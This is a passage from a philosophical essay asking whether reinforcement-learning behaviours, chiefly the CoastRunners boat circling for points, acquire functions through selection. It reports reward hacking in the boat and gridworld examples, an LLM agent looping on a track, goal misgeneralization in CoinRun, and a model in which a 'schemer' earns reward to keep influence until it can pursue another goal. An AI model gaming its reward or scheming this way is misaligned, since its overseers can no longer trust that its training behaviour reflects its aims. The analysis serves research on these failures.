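This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population. A type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the type's advantage over the average. Circling's advantage is 1.2 − (1 + 0.2*p*), or 0.2(1 − *p*), and multiplying by *p* gives the same result as before. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses this equation for the spread of long beaks among finches, with the beaks' fitness advantage in place of 0.2.

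| Share of episodes spent circling | Growth under the natural gradient | Growth under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00198 | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| 99% | 0.00198 | 0.00002 |

Going from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.9 takes about 22 units of time under the natural gradient and about 133 under the ordinary one. The units are arbitrary, and a higher learning rate could close that gap, but the two curves would still have different shapes. If the policy starts out circling in only 1 percent of episodes, it reaches 10 percent in 12 units under the natural gradient, roughly half the time it then needs to reach 90 percent. Under the ordinary gradient, going from 1 to 10 percent takes about 475 units, more than three times as long as going from 10 to 90 percent.

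Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace this slowness to an extra factor in the ordinary gradient, the action's own probability. Their example is a coin-matching game against an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails after that. By the time the opponent switches, the ordinary gradient has made tails so improbable that the learner is slow to return to it. Removing the factor takes one line of code and produces an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in simple cases.

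### What the shared equation proves

Economists noticed the connection long before this. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a mathematical model of learning developed by R. R. Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s converges to the replicator equation when learning proceeds in very small steps. They presented this as "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". In their working paper of the same title, they are more guarded, stating conditions under which the learning model matches the equation and allowing that these conditions may not hold.

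A simple rule of this kind shows why the match occurs. After each episode, the learner shifts its probabilities towards whatever it just did, by 1 percent of the remaining distance for each unit of return. At *p* = 0.1, an episode of circling raises *p* by 0.012 × 0.9 = 0.0108, and an episode of racing lowers it by 0.010 × 0.1 = 0.001. Circling happens in 10 percent of episodes and racing in 90 percent, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.0108 − 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00018. This is one hundredth of the 0.018 in the table because the step is 1 percent.

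According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), an idealised form of PPO, a more recent and widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, similarly follows the replicator equation when its steps are very small.

The equation describes only how shares change, and very different processes can change shares in the same way. It therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is selection, or that selection does for the boat whatever it does for zebras. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* notes that biologists first proposed the equation for the growth of a population of organisms with a single set of chromosomes, and that it also describes people who imitate others in proportion to how much better those others are doing. Organisms reproduce and imitators copy one another's strategies, but the learner in the example has only a number that goes up and down. A theorist who requires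 copying therefore cannot tell from the equation whether any took place.

The likeness is also looser for the ordinary gradient, which is the more common starting point in practice. In the replicator equation, a rare type grows about as fast per head as its advantage allows. Well-fed bacteria, for example, do not divide much more slowly when their strain is uncommon. When circling makes up 1 percent of episodes, its growth per head is 0.198 under the replicator equation but 0.00196 under the ordinary gradient, about a hundred times less, just because it is rare.

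*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses among several fixed ways of behaving, each with its own logit. It proves that if two of these tie for the highest return and another does worse, training with the ordinary gradient keeps increasing the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the two would stay the same. So if clockwise and anticlockwise laps of the lagoon earned equal points, the boat could come to favour clockwise laps more and more because it began with more of them. A behaviour's growth during training is therefore not enough to show that it did better than every rival.

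The equations support the history condition in one respect. In both, the 0.2 is the difference between the two returns, so *p* would not have changed if circling had earned 1.0. In this example, circling therefore becomes common because of what it earns, whichever gradient the programmer uses.

### Whether one lap is a copy of another

Millikan tests for copying by considering what would have happened if the earlier thing had been different. For example, a photocopy would have read "Tuesday" if the original had. To apply the test to the boat, suppose that its policy varies the width of its laps around an average of 40 metres. After each lap, the training program moves this average by 1 percent of the difference between the lap's width and 40 metres, towards the lap's width if the lap scored better than usual and away from it if the lap scored worse.

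One lap is 42 metres wide and scores well, so the average becomes 40.02. If that lap had been 43 metres wide and scored just as well, the average would have become 40.03, and later laps would have been about a centimetre wider. Later laps therefore depend on this one in the right direction, though only weakly. Millikan's test sets no minimum strength for this dependence, and over many updates these small effects could add up to a close resemblance.

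Unsuccessful laps are harder to compare to parents in inheritance. Suppose the 43-metre lap brings the boat back late and scores badly. The program then moves the average away from it, to 39.97, and later laps are less like this lap than they would have been without it. Nothing like this happens in inheritance. A plain zebra that suffers many fly bites may have few foals, but those foals still tend to be plain. Inheritance makes offspring resemble their parents, and selection separately affects how many offspring there are. The training update combines these effects in one step, so a lap's score determines whether later laps become more or less like it. The simple learning rule described earlier avoids this because it always moves towards the action just taken, but many modern methods compare each result with the usual one and can move away from actions that do worse.

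Most laps do not have even this relation to each other. A boat may complete dozens of laps between updates, all steered by the same weights. Changing one of these laps would not change the policy that produced another, so they are like two photocopies of a single letter, which Millikan does not count as copies of each other. The next update combines the results of all these laps. If laps 38 and 42 metres wide both score well, their effects cancel and the average stays at 40 metres, a width that neither lap had.

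Perhaps training copies the policy rather than the lap. An update adds a small change to the old weights, so if the old weights had been different, the new ones would have differed in almost exactly the same way. The policy therefore passes the test for copying, but so does a rock, which is hard on Tuesday because it was hard on Monday. If every lasting thing counts as a series of copies of itself, the copying requirement no longer excludes anything.

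Lasting and reproducing can still be hard to tell apart. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, describes a large organism that has one large and one small offspring and survives. A biologist who counts only types would get the same result if the organism had left two large offspring and one small one and then died. Bourrat uses this equivalence to argue that a measure of heredity should count parents that persist as well as their offspring. But the equivalence holds only for the count, and doesn't make the surviving organism its own offspring. Millikan's theory is about what descends from what, so the equivalence wouldn't justify a follower of Millikan in saying that a lasting policy reproduces itself at every step.

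It is more natural to say that one policy lasts through training while its tendencies change. Someone who already treats repeated performances of a learned skill as copies, as Millikan does, can point out that later laps depend weakly on earlier successful ones. This dependence is causal, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted that the laps were copies.

### Copying from computer to computer

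Reinforcement learning clearly involves some copying. When an agent plays hundreds of games at once, engineers commonly give each game its own worker, a program that runs a copy of the current policy. The workers send their results to a central program, which updates the weights and sends the new ones back. Each worker's weights are then a copy of the central weights by any test. If a central weight had been different, it would have been different in every worker too.

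But this copying does not favour any variant. Suppose one worker's boat happens to enter the lagoon and scores very well while the other boats keep to the course. That worker's weights do not spread, because every worker already had the same weights. Its results alter the central weights, and all the workers receive the altered version regardless of how they scored. Millikan's definition requires things that lacked the useful character and did worse as a result, and there are none among identical workers.

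Engineers sometimes use population-based training, in which they train several policies with different weights side by side and periodically overwrite the weaker ones with exact copies of the stronger. If the stronger policies were stronger because they circled, circling would be why they were copied. Their descendants' circling would then have a direct function on Millikan's theory, or at least as good a claim to one as anything in a computer could have. The evolutionary algorithms behind some other early exploits work similarly.

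Nothing OpenAI published suggests that it trained the boat this way. It may have trained several agents and kept the one that scored best, which would be a rather crude kind of retention, and copying would happen only when somebody duplicated the file. A function that depended on this would also have an odd source, because it would come from what happened after the agent had learned to circle, not from the thousands of updates that produced the habit.

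### Trying an action and being given the answer

Selected-effects theories also require that earlier instances of a behaviour had the effect in question. Whether they did depends on where the information used in a training update comes from.

A network that learns by imitation, like the mimic trained on recordings of the boat's agent, need not have such a history. Each update makes the recorded key presses more probable, whether or not the network has ever produced them, so it could learn to circle before its own boat had hit a target. In reinforcement learning from sampled actions, the boat must first complete a lap by chance or exploration, and only the reward it collects can make a second lap more likely. This is much closer to the history that Garson and Millikan describe.

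Barzdukas and colleagues used both kinds of training on one small language model. They first trained it on 1,500 written examples in the style of two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused when they were labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions differed only in their label.

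The model learned Alice's way of answering from the written examples, before that style had earned any reward. The style became dominant in the second stage because the model's own answers in that style had earned rewards. A selected-effects theorist could reasonably say that the style acquired the function of earning reward only in the second stage.

Some methods that learn from reward depend less on what the agent has tried. Hennes and colleagues discuss "all-actions" updates, in which the learner adjusts the probability of every available action. In the simplest case, it can see what each action would have earned. The Hedge algorithm works this way, and they note that it is equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps. Under Hedge, an action can go from rare to dominant without the learner ever choosing it. The equation would be the same as for the finches, but there would be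 no earlier instances of the action to have produced the effect that a selected-effects function requires.

In a video game, the agent doesn't know what every key press would have earned, so the version of the method that Hennes and colleagues built for neural networks also learns to estimate each action's value. An action could then become more likely because its estimate was too high, not because of anything it had achieved. If the boat learned with such a method, some of its early turns towards the lagoon may have arisen this way. But these estimates change with later returns, so a habit that lasted through a long training run would still have depended on points the boat actually scored.

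### Rocks, and what makes a population

Garson's theory allows for functions without copying. But it requires a population, so that hard rocks don't count as having functions just because they outlast soft ones on a beach.

Garson first replied that one rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. After Neander gave the example of rocks grinding together in a pile, Garson added that members of a population must interact widely, but the rocks in Conley's shaken container do that too. Other critics found similar cases in nature. The philosopher Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall, in which rocks smash into each other all the way down a mountain. Bourrat used smaller stones on a beach, which each wave lifts and mixes so that every stone can strike many others. On Garson's account, small stones in the surf would then form a population and large ones in a pile would not, but that difference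 is hard to take seriously as a reason to give functions only to the small stones.

Garson credits Schulte with the insight that led to a better answer. In 2021 Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, and that one thing competes with another when it harms the other's chances by doing something that improves its own. Two hungry mice compete when they run for the same food pellet and the faster one gets it. A mouse that falls off a ledge and lands on another isn't competing with it. Neither is a hard rock that grinds down a soft one, since the rock gains nothing and wears itself away.

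Garson found this definition too broad in one way and too narrow in another. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the other animals by doing something that benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. And animals that help each other reach the water belong to one population as much as animals that push each other aside. So in 2024 Garson redefined a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing because their use of a common resource affects one another's ability to use it. Rocks in a shaken container don't use anything, so they don't form a population however often they collide.

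Bourrat's deeper objection is that selection doesn't require individuals to interact. He borrows an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. One strain divides faster and becomes more common, although neither takes food from the other. Sober gives the example of two plants at the edge of a desert, one of which withstands drought better. The simplest textbook models of natural selection also leave out interaction between individuals. Bourrat concludes that resisting erosion is a function of the rocks, but an uninteresting one. He suggests that functions come in degrees, depending on how much adaptation the selection has produced, and that biologists could measure this.

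Garson replies that if a population is just whatever lives within some boundary, such as the wolves of Idaho, then its extent depends on who draws the boundary, and functions would depend on people's interests. But interactions between individuals exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. He also rejects functions for rocks because biologists do not speak of rocks as malfunctioning. A rock with no valuable minerals may disappoint a prospector, but it has not malfunctioned.

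This is a fair reason to prefer interactions to geographic boundaries, but it does not resolve the bacteria case. While food is plentiful, the two strains do not affect each other's ability to feed. By the 2024 definition they are not a population, so the trait that makes one strain divide faster gains no function from that strain's success. That is a problem for Garson, who says his theory preserves every function the traditional theory allows. The broth would eventually run out and the strains would then compete, but it seems strange that the trait would have no function until then.

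### What circling and racing could compete for

To apply Garson's definition to the boat, we have to treat its dispositions to circle, to race and perhaps to drift along the wall as the individuals. Garson treats the infant's dispositions to cry in different ways like this, so he could hardly object in principle. We would still have to identify the common resource that the boat's dispositions use.

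A policy's dispositions seem to compete for probability. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so when the probability of circling rises from 10 to 90 percent, the combined probability of everything else falls from 90 to 10 percent.

But a disposition's probability measures its strength and is not something the disposition uses, as a mouse uses food. Shares of anything add up to 1, including the shares of hard and soft rocks on the beach. As the soft rocks wear away, the hard ones make up more of the total without competing for it. If a share of the total counted as a resource, the rocks would have functions, which is the result Garson was trying to avoid.

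Playing time is a better candidate, because it is limited and both circling and racing need it to be strengthened. Each episode has a fixed amount of time, and the boat can't race the course while it circles in the lagoon. During that time the training program gathers results only about circling, so circling improves and racing doesn't. This also satisfies Schulte's stricter idea of competition, because circling deprives racing of practice through the same behaviour that gets circling reinforced.

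Circling and racing compete for playing time because the boat can't do both at once. A critic could object that everything takes time, including what happens to rocks, but rocks don't compete for it, since a hard rock and a soft one can sit in the surf at the same time. Running hundreds of games in parallel increases the total playing time, but the two behaviours still compete within each game. The argument depends on the algorithm, because under Hedge an option can grow stronger without being played. For an agent that learns from what it does, playing time seems to me to be the kind of resource Garson's definition requires.

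The network may not contain separate competitors at all. When one connection between brain cells disappears and another survives, the survivor already existed as a distinct thing. In an artificial network, the same weights steer the boat in the lagoon and on the course, so an update that improves circling also changes the weights used for racing. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, point out that when training examples pull the weights in different directions, the weights may end up at intermediate values that suit none of the examples. They also describe how training on a new task overwrites what a network learned for an old one. An update therefore seems to alter a single network rather than retain one competitor over another.

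Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on the other side, because Alice and Bob were distinct ways of answering that shared one set of weights. In another experiment, they labelled questions with years and built a model from three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year, which was 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused later ones. The 2026 policy supplied only 5 percent of the original examples. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant, and further training on questions labelled 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96 percent. A rare policy can evidently survive in shared weights while another dominates, and take over when the rewards change.

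But the researchers built those rivals deliberately, and they warn that natural cases may not resemble them closely. Whether the boat's network ever contained anything similar depends on its training history, which was not recorded. If the boat raced passably before it found the lagoon, circling displaced an established habit of racing. If circling developed directly from random steering, there may never have been a definite rival, only a vague tendency that became more definite.

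Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, avoid the problem by defining selection differently. They describe reinforcement learning as selecting "cognitive patterns", computations inside a system that affect what it does. A pattern is selected when it gains influence over the system's actions, so it doesn't have to make copies of itself or outlast anything. This definition fits the boat well. But they aim to predict how AI systems will behave, and a definition can be useful for that without showing that gaining influence is enough to give a pattern a function.

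### Selection with no population

Arthur, a computer scientist, drops populations as well as reproduction. He argues that a single thing can undergo what he calls cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. How long its present state lasts is similar to how long its recent states lasted, a condition he calls memory.

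His main example adapts a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins and Neander. A single combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the target is a phrase from *Hamlet*. Spinning all the wheels every second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock reaches the phrase in about ten minutes, without ever reproducing.

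Bourrat thinks that things which merely last are extremely unlikely to develop complex adaptations, even if they change at random, because a helpful change in one of them cannot spread to the others. But the lock succeeds without any such spread, because helpful changes build up in the same object. Arthur shows that if the right letters slip out of place too often, the search becomes no better than guessing, but a trained network can retain helpful changes well enough to avoid this. The boat's timing very probably improved in small steps, each building on the last, so even by Bourrat's standard its circling would have a more substantial function than a rock's hardness.

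Arthur also gives a simpler reason to exclude the beach. When granite weathers, the quartz survives and the softer minerals wash away, but nothing new appears. He compares this to pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves. Cumulative selection needs a continuing supply of variation, which a learning agent has and a sieve lacks. This seems to explain the difference between the rocks and the boat better than any count of collisions does.

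He discusses neural networks only briefly and, he says, mainly to stimulate ideas. He considers gradient descent, the standard method of supervised training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction most reduces its errors. The weights vary because each update uses a random selection of the data. Weights that give good results change more slowly than weights that give poor ones, so good states last longer. A small learning rate provides the memory.

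Arthur concedes that this variation is not fully random, since the gradient pushes it towards improvement. He thinks counting this biased search as selection does little harm, and compares it to breeding domestic animals. The concession matters more for functions than he suggests. In the lock example, a wheel turns blindly and stops when it happens to land on the right letter, so the result explains why the letter is still there. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which change would help before making it. Reinforcement learning from sampled actions fits Arthur's conditions better than his own example does, because the boat tries actions at random. Even so, the random variation is in the boat's actions rather than in the weights, where the lasting changes are made.

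Measuring success by how long a state lasts also has a problem. In the worked example, the table shows that a policy that circles 1 percent of the time changes exactly as slowly as one that circles 99 percent of the time. By Arthur's measure the two states are equally persistent, even though the second earns much more. Training eventually leaves the first state and settles near the second because of this difference in return, not because of persistence.

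Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. He does not claim that such a feature has a function or that it can malfunction. Bourrat supplies a possible link, since he accepts the view that a trait's functions are the effects for which it is an adaptation. But by "adaptation" Bourrat means a product of natural selection, and Arthur's category is far wider. It could include the proportion of sunlight that the Earth reflects, if that proportion has lasted because it kept the planet fit for life. Anyone who combined the two views to give the boat's circling a function would have to consider giving one to the Earth's reflectivity as well, and then explain what it would mean for reflectivity to malfunction.

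## Which effect of circling was selected, and what would count as a malfunction

Even if training selected the circling in whatever sense a theory of function requires, it remains unclear what the circling is for. Each lap turned the boat, knocked over targets and raised the score, which raised the reward sent to the training program. It also set the boat on fire, ran it into other boats and kept it from finishing the race. We need to know which of these effects are functions before we can tell when the circling has failed.

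### What training favoured and what came along with it

Sober explains the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* with a child's toy full of balls. The toy has several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom when a child shakes it. The smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because color makes no difference to whether a ball falls through.

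We can test each effect of circling in the same way, by asking whether training would still have strengthened the habit if circling had lacked that effect but earned the same points. A boat that never caught fire but hit the same targets would have earned the same reward, so the fires, like the colour of the balls, were not selected for. The same is probably true of most of the crashes. But if the boat regularly bounced off a wall to get back to the targets, those collisions helped it score, and training favoured them for that reason. Clark and Amodei's description doesn't suggest this, but it doesn't rule it out.

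Finishing the race can't be the effect for which circling was selected. A boat that stays in the lagoon doesn't finish, so no earlier lap had this effect, and it can't explain why the habit lasted. It is less clear whether avoiding the finish was selected. If crossing the line ended the episode, a boat that stayed away had more time to score, and training may have favoured circling partly for that reason.

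This leaves turning, hitting targets, raising the score and raising the reward. Each brought about the next, and training would not have kept the habit if any had been missing. Neander described a similar biological case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In a population of antelopes, a change in the shape of haemoglobin increases the animals' uptake of oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground with richer summer pasture, so they become healthier and leave more offspring. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects, because each was part of how it helped the antelopes.

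People say that haemoglobin is for carrying oxygen, not for leaving offspring. Every adaptation helped some ancestor leave offspring, so mentioning this tells us nothing about haemoglobin in particular. Likewise, anything that training strengthened for its effects raised reward, so mentioning reward tells us nothing about the boat's circling in particular. Mentioning turning is equally uninformative, because turning is what circling consists of. The most informative description is that the circling is for hitting targets. It is also for scoring points and raising reward, but only in the sense that haemoglobin is also for leaving offspring.

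### Flies, pellets and points

In training, the effects in this chain always occurred together, but later one could occur without the others. Whether the circling had succeeded would then depend on which effect we call its function.

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in frogs. A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. It will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. That snap is a mistake if the function of the frog's detection system is to pick out flies, but a success if its function is to pick out small, dark, moving things. Jerry Fodor asked what would decide between these functions if all the flies in the frog's surroundings were small, dark and moving, and nothing else there was. Snapping at one would always have been snapping at the other, so past success would fit both descriptions equally well.

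Neander's answer depends on what the frog can detect. Its eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. So Neander concludes that the frog's brain represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan looks instead at the mechanism that uses the signal. Tongue-flicking fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food, so for Millikan the signal represents food. A third response is to accept that there is no precise answer. Karl Bergman, for example, compares the uncertainty to ordinary vagueness and doubts that it spreads to human beliefs.

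These theories are about what a brain state represents, and a steering habit need not represent anything. But the same difficulty arises for the boat, as some imaginary changes to CoastRunners show.

| What happens when the boat circles | Hits targets | Raises the score | Raises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game works as it did in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The targets fall but are worth no points | Yes | No | No |
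| The game awards points for each turn, without any targets | No | Yes | Yes |
| The score rises but the software misreads it as unchanged | Yes | Yes | No |

As far as anyone has reported, only the first row occurred in training. If hits, points and reward always went together, we can't tell from the training history which of the other rows would count as success.

In the game as it was, the boat earned its points in the lagoon by hitting targets, so the hits helped to cause the changes in the weights. Someone might object that only the reward mattered, because selection is about causes and not just about what goes together, and the training program would have changed the weights in the same way whatever had produced the reward. The program would have done so, but the hits were still among the causes. Sober's test separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and doesn't distinguish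 between successive causes in a single chain.

### A boat race with two scores

Effects are easier to judge when training sometimes produced one without the other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simplified version of the boat race in which the agent's reward differs from the designers' aim. The agent moves one square at a time around a small square track with four arrow tiles. Each step costs 1 point, and entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction earns 3. The designers also keep a second score, which the agent never receives, that counts clockwise movement around the track and subtracts anticlockwise movement.

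Two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect a high reward while doing badly on the hidden score. The agents repeatedly stepped on and off an arrow tile instead of going round the track.

The exploit earns as much as completing laps. A lap takes eight steps and crosses all four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Dithering for eight steps enters the same tile four times and also earns 4 points. The rewards come in the same order, a gain of 2 followed by a loss of 1, so discounting later rewards favors neither. Over a full episode of 100 steps, both earn 50 points.

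The reward therefore gave dithering no advantage over lapping. It favoured both over wandering, so a selected-effects theorist could say that dithering persisted because it collected reward. The agent probably dithered rather than lapped because dithering was easier to find. An agent that has just entered an arrow tile needs only to step back and forth, while a lap requires the right move on eight different squares. The task's rewards make it a poor model of CoastRunners, where, according to Clark and Amodei, circling in the lagoon scored higher than finishing the course could.

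The experiment shows that an effect can matter greatly to designers without influencing what an agent learns. Progress round the track was not part of the reward, so training couldn't favour any behaviour for making progress as such. The experiment can't show whether dithering is for entering arrow tiles or for raising reward, because the two always occurred together.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten policies that researchers trained on the same track, but with a reward for progress around it instead of for arrow tiles, because a policy trained on the arrow-tile reward alone finds the exploit by itself. A well-behaved policy that goes round clockwise would still earn 3 points at each arrow tile under the arrow-tile reward, but those points, like the green of the balls, had no influence on its training. A policy trained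 on arrow tiles might make exactly the same lap, but the points would then be part of the reason the habit lasted.

The dithering can also appear without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the track and told them which moves were available but not what earned reward. In one run, GPT-5-mini started looping between two squares after step 36 of 50 and never stopped, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Reward on this track had never strengthened that loop, so the loop had no selected function of the kind that dithering might have in A2C. At most, it could get one from the model's earlier training.

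Çağatan and Zhao call the loop an exploit, but it isn't clear that looping increased the visible reward, and the agent may just have been stuck. Over 100 episodes, GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07 and also did far better on the hidden score.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, another video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

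In training, the agent had always reached the wall and the coin together by going right. The researchers separated going right from reaching the wall by building a wall that the agent could pass through. If the agent had been seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The part that chose actions had come to rely on going right as a proxy for getting the coin, while the critic had come to rely on the wall.

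Success rates can hide a result like this, because an agent that runs right will bump into many coins by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the ordinary way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The ordinarily trained agent may have done slightly better because it got stuck or killed less often.

In the coin experiment, only the coin brought reward. Running right earned points because the coin was there, so on a selected-effects theory the running has the function of getting the coin. If the coin had been at the left, training would have favoured running left. The tests in the altered levels show what the agent responds to now, not which past effect made the habit last, so they don't support the conclusion that training selected the agent for running right and not for getting the coin. Similarly, a frog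 responds to small, dark, moving things even though its ancestors benefited from them as food.

Changing the training is more informative about selection. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The resulting agent followed the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. In both training setups, running to the end sometimes missed the coin, so training could favour agents that looked for it.

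Nobody has published a test like this for the CoastRunners agent. Someone could move the lagoon's targets, or leave them in place and remove their points, and watch where the boat went. If it kept making the same circles, that would suggest it steered by the lagoon's shape or a fixed rhythm, but it would not show that hitting targets had never been the circling's function. To find out whether training favoured circling because it hit targets or because it earned points, researchers would have to train new boats on a game in which some targets were worth nothing.

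### Motives that fit the same history

Many people who describe the boat are more interested in what it was trying to achieve than in what its behaviour is for. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model treats training as a process that gives some patterns of computation more influence over a system's actions. It shows why past training often can't settle what a system is trying to achieve either. They use "motivation" to mean a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result, without assuming that the system has separate parts for beliefs and desires.

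To predict which motivations training will favour, they draw a diagram of causes and effects, including the events that give a pattern more influence. Training favours a motivation if acting on it brings about those events. In their example of a system trained to write computer code, three very different types do equally well. A reward-seeker aims for the reward itself. A schemer has a different long-term goal and earns reward to keep its influence until it can achieve that goal. The third type has a mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together produce the behaviour training rewards. All three can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards.

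The CoastRunners network was probably too simple to scheme, but a milder version of the problem applies to it. It may have turned towards the green targets themselves, tracked a rising score, or just repeated a sequence of turns that suited the lagoon, which would hardly count as a motive. Any of these would have produced the same laps and the same reinforcement.

In the model, a system's motive can also differ from the function of its behaviour. Suppose a system tries to raise the reward figure in its log files. If the best way to do this is to perform well on the task, its reward rises too, and training strengthens the motive. But the logged figure only records the reward and doesn't cause the strengthening, so raising it would be the system's aim without being a selected function of its behaviour. A reliable correlation is enough for Mallen and Shlegeris's predictions, but selected-effects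 theories require the effect to have helped cause the strengthening.

Philosophers similarly disagree about what training selects for in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that a model's immediate function is to predict the next piece of text, but argue that further training on human ratings can give it the function of producing true statements, because raters reward answers that match the facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, replies that the first stage of training makes a model's internal features represent which words occur together, and that the later stage redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, also objects that the model gets its connection to the world from the raters. Truth and approval are like the coin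 and the end of the level, except that they sometimes differ during training, whenever a rater is wrong. Approval then earns the reward, which supports the critics. But when raters approve of an answer because they have checked it, its truth helps to cause the reward, so truth may still be one of the things that training selects for.

### What the points were good for

A heart's pumping keeps an animal alive, but it is hard to identify anything that benefited from the boat's points. Antoine Dussault's service criterion (2023) is relevant here because it requires, roughly, that an effect do something for a larger system, beyond helping the trait itself to last. Godfrey-Smith's requirement that a trait add to the fitness of a larger system has a similar purpose.

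The obvious larger system is the agent, but points didn't keep it running as food keeps an infant alive. The computers would presumably have run a low-scoring boat for just as long, unless OpenAI discarded its weaker agents. If the criterion requires a service to help the system last, the circling probably fails it. Drug-seeking probably fails it too. Garson's theory allows drug-seeking to have a function even though it harms the user, so some people will count its exclusion in the criterion's favour.

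A more generous reading would count anything that helps a system reach its goals as a service to that system. On Butlin's account, the agent has the goal of a higher return, and circling serves that goal. But training preserves behaviour because it brings reward, so almost any behaviour that meets the contribution condition would also count as a service to the agent. The extra requirement would then exclude hardly anything.

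The circling did nothing for the researchers' original aim. People later used it as an illustration, but that use didn't help preserve the behavior. If a trait must provide a real benefit to have a function, that counts against the circling having a function from its training. People who already accept functions without benefits, as Garson does, have little reason to add this requirement.

### Four ways for the circling to fail

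If the circling has the function of hitting targets, it can fail because something is wrong with the steering or because the surroundings no longer allow the steering to work. The second kind of failure is not a malfunction, just as a healthy heart is not malfunctioning when it can't keep someone alive after they have lost most of their blood. On Millikan's historical view, the normal conditions for the boat are those of its scoring laps, when the targets reappeared on time and the game ran at its usual speed.

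A mistimed turn comes closest to a malfunction, but whether it counts as one depends on the cause. If another boat rams the agent's boat, the cause is external. If someone has damaged the file that holds the weights and the boat now turns too late on every lap, its steering is defective in the way a leaking heart valve is. In an intermediate case, the policy presses the left key at the crucial moment with a probability of 98 percent, so about one lap in fifty goes wrong even though every weight is just as training left it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes malfunction broadly enough to include this, since the habit fails to do what it is for in circumstances in which it should. But the boat also found better turns during training through this kind of random variation, so it seems more accurate to call such a lap a failed attempt by a mechanism that is working normally.

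If the targets stop reappearing, the boat may go on circling through empty water. Like a frog in a tank of pellets, it is doing what used to work in a place where it no longer can. Whether the circling was selected for hitting targets, scoring points or raising reward, it now fails only because the game has changed. The dispute over which effect was selected would matter if the boat still hit targets but earned no points for them. The circling would then succeed at hitting targets and fail at scoring, though the steering would still not be defective.

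A new course is harder to judge because the agent may behave so badly that it seems broken. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode, with average returns of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Langosco and colleagues distinguish failures like this, in which an agent loses its competence, from the CoinRun agent's skilful run to the wrong place. Neither is a malfunction by a historical standard, because the weights were intact and the surroundings differed from those in which the behaviour had been rewarded. The same would apply to a CoastRunners boat that made tight, well-timed circles in an empty bay on another course.

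An unfamiliar setting can still count as normal, however. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels, so a new level of the same kind, with the coin in its usual place, is normal for it. If the boat practised on only one course, far less variety would be normal for it. The range of normal conditions therefore depends on how varied the training was, and there may be no exact point at which a strange level becomes abnormal.

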